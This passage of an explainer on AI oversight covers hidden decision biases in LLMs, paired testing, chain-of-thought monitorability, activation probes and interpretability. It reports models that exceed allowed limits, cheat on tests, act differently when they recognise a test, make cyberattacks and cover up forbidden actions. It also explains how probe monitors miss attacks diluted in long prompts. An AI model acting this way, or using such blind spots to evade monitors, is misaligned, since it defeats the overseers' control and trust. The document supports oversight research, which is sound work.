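Each test uses the Bonferroni correction for the number of factors. A test can end early if the evidence is very strong, and the threshold is much stricter in the first stages. Together, the stopping rules reduced the amount of testing by about a third compared with testing everything on every input.

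### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 résumés with job descriptions), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit university applicants (1,500 synthetic applications).

The table shows how much each factor raised the acceptance rate in the models where the search flagged it. The ranges cover different models and ways of signalling the same factor, such as changing a first name or pronoun.

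| Task | Factor favoured | Models | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black-sounding name or similar cue | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
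| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Karvonen and Marks had already found the gender and race biases in hiring, having manually chosen which biases to test for. They reported larger effects, of 6 to 12 points, but also found that biases shrink when a model reasons before it answers.

Nobody had listed the language factors for these tasks. QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish even though the job description didn't mention languages, and a follow-up test suggested the preference was partly for an ethnic or cultural background, not just for knowing another language. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal English. Unlike the gender and ethnicity effects, these preferences weren't consistent across the three tasks.

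Some of these factors might be acceptable. A university could decide to consider an applicant's background, and a lender might think clear writing indicates care. The search can't determine which factors are acceptable, but it gives the lender a list to review that the lender could not have got from the model's written reasoning.

The models' reasoning does mention many of the factors that influence their decisions. On the loan task, the check for cited factors removed about 97% of the candidate factors for QwQ-32B. Many factors with significant effects, such as how near an applicant lived to the job, also dropped out because the models discussed them.

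### One sentence about religion

Two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan in one version, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the loan in the other, deciding that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion in either version.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often across all 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the two versions received different decisions.

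The test of significance is McNemar's test, and some invented counts that roughly match these results show how it works:

| Decision on each pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same for both versions | 2,145 |
| Only the minority-religion version gets the loan | 224 |
| Only the majority-religion version gets the loan | 131 |

The difference in approvals is 224 − 131 = 93, which is 3.7% of 2,500. If religion made no difference, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With 355 flips, we would expect about 177.5 in each direction, give or take 9.4 (half the square root of 355). The count of 224 is 46.5 above that, or 4.9 times the typical chance variation. McNemar's statistic is the square of this ratio, which simplifies to

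(224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) = 8,649 / 355 ≈ 24.

If religion had no effect, fewer than one test in a million would give a value this high. The formula leaves out the 2,145 pairs in which both versions got the same decision, because those pairs don't show which version gets favorable decisions more often.

Pairing makes the test more precise because both versions of an application describe the same income, debts and job. If the engineer instead compared 2,500 minority-religion applicants with 2,500 different applicants, and the model approved about half of each group, chance would typically move the difference by 1.4 percentage points. With the pairs above, chance typically moves it by about 0.75 points.

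The search can still miss small biases. If it tests 100 factors, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.05%. With 355 flips, the counts in the two directions would then have to differ by about 66, or 2.6 percentage points, for the search to detect a bias. It would almost always miss a bias of one point, which would change 50 decisions a week if it applied to all of the lender's 5,000 applicants.

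### Why one transcript can't reveal the bias

A real applicant submits only one version of an application. The officer who reads the refusal sees a high debt-to-income ratio, which is a good reason to refuse a loan. The bias is in how much weight the model gives the ratio, and the officer has no second version of the application to compare.

Even the other version wouldn't show for certain whether religion changed the decision in a single case. In the invented counts, 131 pairs flipped against the minority-religion version, perhaps because of the change in wording or the random choices that language models often make as they write. If all 131 were due to chance, and chance is equally likely to flip a pair in either direction, then about 131 of the 224 flips in favour of minority-religion applicants were also due to chance. Only the other 93, or 42%, would be due to religion, and nobody could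 tell which 93. That is a much weaker basis for judging a single case than the 92% in the hint example.

So the effect is a property of many decisions taken together. A second language model could read every transcript perfectly for signs of bias and still miss the effect, because most transcripts contain no sign of it.

Pooling live decisions doesn't help much either. Suppose 200 of the lender's weekly applicants mention a minority religion. Raising their approval rate by 3.7 points means about seven more loans a week, but chance alone would typically move that rate by 3.5 points. The lender could collect a year of decisions, but these applicants may also differ from the others in income and debt. A paired test could give the lender the answer in a day, before it released the model.

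### How reliable the search is

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search on planted biases by instructing one of the Gemma models to favour or disfavour each of 20 factors, either openly or while keeping the bias out of its reasoning. The search detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 open ones. An explicit instruction probably has a stronger effect than a preference learned in training, so the search may detect a smaller share of learned biases.

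They also repeated the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds. Gender bias appeared in all five runs and a preference for proficient English in four. No run contradicted another, but one did not detect the English preference, so a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no such bias.

Another language model checked whether the reasoning cited a factor, and it agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples. Most of its mistakes were marking a citation where people found none, which would hide real biases. Edits can cause the opposite error, creating apparent biases that aren't real. They sometimes produced odd applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, and a model may react to the oddity. If names that sound female also suggest certain occupations, part of an apparent gender effect could come from those occupations.

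Only 67% of the detected biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, although every one passed a much stricter test. This may be because the intervals were calculated as if the two versions were separate samples, which loses the precision gained by pairing them.

The search's main limit is that it tests only factors that a model or a person has proposed. The proposals here came from 30 inputs. If the lender's applications mention the partner's app by name, a language model might well suggest that as a factor. It is less likely to suggest that incomes rounded to the nearest thousand matter, even though rounding can stand in for S. Engineers can add factors, but only ones they already suspect. *UNMASK*, which also uses a language model to propose patterns, has the same limit.

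### When the reasoning mentions a factor

The search found few unverbalized biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, and none in university admissions. A race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its baseline responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Its admissions responses sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage, while its loan responses might describe the same sort of detail as "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

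Arcuschin and colleagues say that the underlying biases still exist in Grok's admissions decisions, although Grok was more transparent than the other models. A reader of Grok's reasoning would at least know to test for race. The search also counts a dismissal as a citation. If a model calls a factor irrelevant but the factor still shifts its decisions, its reasoning is false, but the search discards the case as verbalized. The lender should therefore run paired tests on factors that the model dismisses in its reasoning as well as on those it leaves out.

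A model's written reasoning can also cite a rule that the model then breaks. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on what it could attack. OpenAI reports that in a set of runs chosen because they were likely to elicit violations, Astra's chain of thought included reasoning about those limits every time, but Astra still often exceeded them. Someone who read only that reasoning might have expected it to comply.

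Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which developers had trained to reason, with a related model that had learned from example answers. On the loan task, the two models had the same number of unverbalized biases, though the biases themselves differed. The check for cited factors removed almost the same share of candidates for each model (97.0% and 97.2%). This is one comparison on one task, but it gives no sign that training a model to reason makes its explanations more faithful.

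### When a model needs its written reasoning

The strongest argument for reading a chain of thought is that a model can't do some tasks without one. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, distinguishing reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that helps compute it.

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word or piece of a word it writes. If a task needs more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Suppose the lender asks for the balance of a loan after 36 months of irregular payments. A model that can't calculate this without intermediate results must write out the balances as it goes. If it gets month 7 wrong, the later balances will be wrong too, and a reader can trace the error back to month 7. An engineer can test whether the written steps matter by preventing the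 model from writing them and seeing if its accuracy falls.

This supports monitoring written reasoning for behaviour that takes planning. A coding agent that has to work out a complicated way to cheat on a test may need to write down at least part of the plan. OpenAI found that monitors able to read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and outputs. In OpenAI's example, the actions of a model that deliberately does poor work may look like an honest mistake, but its reasoning may reveal the intention.

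But as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, reasoning can be necessary for a task and still not contain all the information the model uses, so both sides can be right. In their loan example, a model may need several written steps to calculate the debt-to-income ratio, but only one more to decide whether the ratio is too high, and religion can influence that last step without any extra writing. Written reasoning is likely to be most informative about long calculations and plans, and least informative about small preferences in a final judgement. Many decisions about credit, hiring and admissions end in such a judgement.

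The argument also depends on which tasks are hard for a given model. As models improve, they may do in a single step what used to take a page of text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their training and design decisions affect it.

### Shorter reasoning in late 2026

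By late 2026, several developers and testers were reporting that reasoning had become less informative. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September and compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor, itself a language model, answered questions about what each model had done. The tests covered three kinds of question:

- whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer;
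- which steps the model took on a problem with only a few possible solutions;
- whether the output had a measurable property, such as code that cheats on its tests.

The score is roughly the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores about 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
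|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at long lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

In these comparisons, nobody encouraged the models to hide anything. Most of the drop happened because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often too short to contain the evidence the monitor needed, and it was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

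The gap remained in two tests, one involving patients' opinions in health questions and the other destructive actions. The planted change shifted Astra's answers overall, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change. This is the same pattern as in the religion example, in a much newer model than any that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often than Sol's did. A monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed those mentions.

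OpenAI broke down the higher score for actions and outputs by test and found clear improvements in only a few, including those health questions. In others, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing out its reasoning, it could still solve a much larger set of tasks than earlier models could, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK institute suggest that the tasks a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. But a model that can do more without written reasoning has less need for it, which weakens the argument from necessity.

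Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. The UK institute warned in May 2026, months before Taylor and colleagues reported their results, that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode.

A model with less informative reasoning doesn't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. A model that is harder to monitor could get fewer flags for the same conduct, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Serious misbehaviour here includes acts such as deleting stored data without permission, which a monitor can usually detect from the actions themselves.

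If the lender already runs paired tests, shorter reasoning matters less to it. These tests compare decisions, so they would detect a preference for S even in a model that wrote nothing before its answer. They can't replace reading the model's reasoning to find out what it is planning in a particular case. OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate in future models, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations, which a model computes whether or not it writes anything down.

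## What a model's internal activity can show

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, typically a few thousand long. A token's first list reflects little more than the token itself. Later layers add information from the text before it, and the last list determines which token the model is likely to write next. For a loan application of 1,000 tokens, a model with 40 layers and 4,000 numbers per list computes 160 million activations.

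Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can store these numbers, but a lender that rents a model over the internet usually can't. The numbers are unlabeled, so an engineer needs a way to interpret them.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects one named property from the activations. Suppose an engineer wants a probe for S. She collects several hundred applications from the partner's app and several hundred others, runs the language model on all of them, and saves the activations from one layer, usually near the middle. A linear probe has one weight for each number in a token's list. Its score for an application is

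score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list for token j, and w · xⱼ means multiplying each number in the list by its weight and adding up the results. The probe converts the score to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + b)), where b is one more adjustable number.

Training the probe works much as it did for the loan model. The loss is −ln p for each application from the app and −ln(1 − p) for each of the others. If the probe gives an application from the app a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Gradient descent adjusts w and b to reduce the total loss, and the language model's own weights stay fixed. In live use, the probe raises an alarm whenever p exceeds a threshold the engineer chose.

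Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token to the billions that a large model performs.

### Information a model has and information it uses

An accurate probe shows that a property is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. If the application names the partner's app, the activations will almost certainly contain that fact, even if the decision doesn't depend on it.

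A simple loan model might have just two activations per application: h₁, which measures debt, and h₂, which is +1 for app users and −1 for everyone else. A probe that reads h₂ detects app use perfectly. If the later layers calculate the loan score as 3 − 2h₁, app use has no effect. If they calculate it as 3 − 2h₁ + 0.5h₂, app users score one point higher than other applicants with the same debt. The probe is equally accurate in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from its accuracy whether app use affects the score.

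To find out, she can change h₂ herself and let the rest of the model run. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a real case. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its existing alignment tests. The improvement was suspicious because the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference from the activations during the tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, so the model's behaviour had apparently depended on recognising that it was in a test.

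Such experiments can make information seem more or less important to the model than it is. The subtraction might have disturbed something else that kept the model well behaved. In other cases, the rest of the network compensates for the change, which researchers call self-repair, so information the model normally uses appears not to matter.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed account of probes in a widely used product. It describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble ordinary security work, such as checking code for weaknesses. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

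Having a second, comparably capable language model read every prompt might have doubled the cost of Google's service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. To make the long attacks, it placed a harmful request before, after or among large collections of code. The attention probe in the table learns to give some tokens more weight than others instead of averaging them equally.

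| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, with long prompts in its training data | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe misses almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose each token of an attack scores 6, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the bias b is zero. If a prompt contains 100 tokens of each, the average is 2.5 and the probe gives a 92% probability of an attack. If the same attack sits among 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probability is 27%, the same as for code alone.

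This is a covariate shift that affects the monitor itself, and Google could not detect it from the probe's alarms. The linear probe would flag very few long prompts in live use, but Google would also expect few flags if almost all of those prompts were harmless.

Adding long prompts to the training data fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive, largely because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Changing how the probe combines its scores was a less expensive fix. The team chose a version that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, calculates a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest result, so the amount of code surrounding an attack doesn't change its score.

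Judging a prompt by its highest-scoring token can cause false alarms, because a prompt of 900,000 tokens has nearly 900,000 chances to produce a high score by accident. One design, which took the highest-scoring token for each of 20 sets of weights, caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model. The probe alone decides the cases it scores very low or very high, and the larger model decides those in between. Passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. One such combination had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

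The larger model can correct only the cases that reach it. The linear probe would give an attack diluted by code the same score as the code alone, so it would probably clear the attack without sending it to the larger model.

Probes are also underspecified, like D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers. The Google team trained each probe design from 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. A version from another seed often did much better on the final tests, but the validation results gave no way to identify it.

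### How much training data a probe needs

Real examples of the behaviour a monitor should catch are often scarce, so developers commonly have a language model write synthetic ones. Checkervarty (2026) tested how many of these a probe needs in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. He trained probes for three properties of a conversation: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the reply could lead to someone's injury, and whether the reply does what the user asked. Each property covers several kinds of conversation. For example, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, or adding invented details.

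| Property | Examples needed before improvement levels off | AUC on other kinds of conversation, generated examples | The same, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 110–170 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 110–350 in most cases | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 350 or more | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The last two columns come from probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others. These results account for most of the difference in the first column. For any single kind, a probe made half of its eventual improvement with about 7 to 11 generated examples, whichever property it was detecting. A probe trained to recognise one kind of high-stakes situation largely recognises the rest, but one trained to spot unjustified refusals may be little better than guessing at spotting invented details, so the developer has to supply examples of every kind.

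Probes trained directly on the test conversations reached AUCs of about 0.98 for all three properties, so the activations contained the information. The weaker probes failed because their training examples did not cover enough kinds of conversation. Developers can use generated examples to measure how well a probe transfers to new kinds of conversation before release, but the last column suggests that the result will be too optimistic. Checkervarty cut conversations off at 1,024 tokens, so his experiments don't cover the problem with long prompts.

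It is harder to write training examples that cover a property when nobody has fully listed its forms. A lender could write examples of a model openly favouring app users, but a probe trained on them might miss a model that favours people whose incomes end in three zeros.

### Moving a probe to another model

Developers also replace models, and a probe trained on one model normally can't work on another. The 500th activation in one has no particular relation to the 500th in the other, and the two models may have different numbers of activations.

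Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, which they call anchors:

1. They run every model on the same anchors, 300 of them in most experiments, and join the activations from all the layers into one long list per anchor.
2. For a new input, they calculate the angle between its list u and each anchor's list v, which is arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|)).
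3. They train a probe on the resulting 300 angles from one model.
4. They apply the same probe, unchanged, to the 300 angles from another model.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their single-model performance above chance. For example, an AUC of 0.90 is 0.40 above chance, so keeping 85% of that margin would leave an AUC of 0.84.

The average hides large differences between tasks. When probes used the model's activations to predict the correct answer to two-choice questions, the AUC barely moved on one set of questions (from 0.962 to 0.959) but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on another. In a safety task, where probes predicted whether a separate classifier would call an exchange unsafe, the AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset, even though the researchers chose the probe that had transferred best among other models.

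Probes also transferred to related datasets, including when the model changed too, and they held up better than ordinary probes when the model was updated. But some transfers failed even though a probe trained directly on the new model could detect the property well. A transferred probe's failure to detect a property is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent, and a developer needs some labelled cases from the new model to check the probe.

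### Finding what nobody named

Every probe so far detects a property that somebody chose in advance. The lender's harder problem is a correlation that nobody suspects.

At first, researchers put much of their hope in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation list as the sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. An engineer can see which entries are active and try to work out what each represents. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that his Google DeepMind team found the method good at suggesting explanations researchers had not expected, but that linear probes and other simple methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The team had also predicted that probes built on dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

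A newer method produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model to translate activations into text and back:

1. **Extract.** Software takes the activation list h for one token from a middle-to-late layer of the model under study.
2. **Describe.** The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description.
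3. **Reconstruct.** The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original list.
4. **Compare.** The squared distance |h − ĥ|² measures how much the description left out. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small distances and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce them further.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation list as input. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the text that had produced each list.

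They measure the match by the fraction of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide the average squared distance by what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average list, then subtract the result from 1. The fraction reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. At 0.7, the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average list.

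A good match shows that the description contains information about the activations. A person may still understand the description differently from the reconstructor, since the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers limit this by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. They also test the descriptions by experiment. In one experiment, a description indicated that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

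### A correlation that the descriptions uncovered

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model switched to Russian, and descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had treated slight cues as signs that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne didn't stop the switch, and the descriptions began referring to Russian before that word appeared. In conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also referred to the new language before the model started writing in it.

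This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In those examples, inferring a foreign language from an English prompt gave the correct answer, so the model learned to do it. Nobody had chosen this shortcut, and the researchers found it without having to specify it in advance.

The researchers also ran a broader test in which automated investigators tried to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Investigators with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without the training data that had caused the behaviour. One team in the earlier hidden-objective exercise had failed because it lacked such data.

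Both successes began with behaviour strange enough to investigate. If a lender's model approves app users slightly too often, the lender has no strange output to prompt an investigation.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Before the release of Opus 4.6, the descriptions also indicated that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without writing this anywhere. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

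Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested these descriptions indirectly, because no record exists of what a model internally takes a conversation to be. They checked whether the descriptions changed as they should. Signs that the model recognised a test were more common in test conversations than in real traffic, and became less common when the researchers rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This supports using the measure to compare groups of conversations, but it doesn't show how often the measure is wrong about an individual conversation.

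### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the input. For example, a description might include the claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the theme is usually right even when the details are wrong. Training may encourage these errors, because the reconstructor could produce nearly the same numbers whether the description names the dynasty or one of its kings.

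Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. That works for investigating a few conversations, but a lender checking 5,000 decisions a week would have to be much more careful, because a description might mention the partner's app when the application has nothing to do with it. The lender can check that claim against the application, but a false claim about why the model refused someone would be much harder to catch.

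### Processing outside the concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that reads a narrower part of the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation list tends to make a model say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the model's last layer would change if each number in an earlier layer rose slightly. The researchers calculate

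J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

over 1,000 prompts, where h is the list for a token at the earlier layer and h_final is the final list for that token or a later one. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendencies. Multiplying a new activation list by J, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" scored highly. When they swapped the part of the activations associated with "Soccer" for the part associated with "Rugby", the model named rugby instead.

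They then split the activations for various concepts into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The expressible part typically held 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it put the intended answer among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength. So a small part of the activations largely determines what the model can report. Across whole activation lists, this part never exceeded 10% of the variance.

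The remainder also affects what the model does. With the expressible part suppressed, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, though it struggled with complex reasoning. In another experiment, the model was given a passage whose grammar called for an adjective next. It used that property both when it supplied an adjective and when researchers asked what part of speech should come next. But while it processed the passage, the word "adjective" appeared among the lens's top results only when they had asked about the part of speech.

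A learned preference for S could work like the grammar. If the preference only has to shift the decision slightly, and the model doesn't have to name the app, the lens may show "debt" and "risk" while the preference affects the outcome through the other 90% or more of the activations. An engineer who finds no trace of S in the words can't conclude that S has no effect on the decision.

Natural language autoencoders are not restricted to the expressible part, because they are trained to reconstruct the whole list. But their score gives little weight to small effects. If S accounts for 0.1% of the variance, mentioning it can raise the fraction explained by at most about 0.001, so the verbalizer gets almost no reward for including it. Someone who has already thought of S could use a probe to detect it anywhere in the activations, but it would be simpler to change the application and see whether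 the decision changes.

The 10% figure depends on the tool. The original lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers usually list at most 25 of them per activation, so some of the remainder may be concepts that the method misses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens also weights every position in its sample equally, including some that add a lot of noise. Their October version sorts activations into groups, discards those that give poor results, and shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include Nanda's independent replication of some of the original findings on an openly available model, so the main pattern is unlikely to be unique to Claude, though the exact share may differ.

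### Why two teams gave up on complete explanation as their main aim

If researchers could describe everything a network computes, they could look for S directly instead of relying on partial readings. The leading teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once worked towards something close to such a full description, but both have since changed their priorities.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change in December 2025. They were disappointed by their own and others' progress, and thought a nearly complete account was still far out of reach. Networks store many concepts in overlapping sets of numbers, and sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error with no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also increasingly rely on long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, so explaining how they compute one token would leave much of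 their behaviour unexplained.

The team also had positive reasons. Newer models show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising tests, and researchers can now check a method by testing whether it solves a specific problem. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the best method was to take the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had produced nothing better. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but later concluded that this measure was a poor guide to whether the method was useful. They don't rule out the more ambitious approach succeeding with time, but now regard it as one of several approaches worth trying.

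Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. His team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal.

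The team's long-term aim was to break networks down into components people can interpret and to describe how these work together. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also does basic research on model cognition and generalisation.
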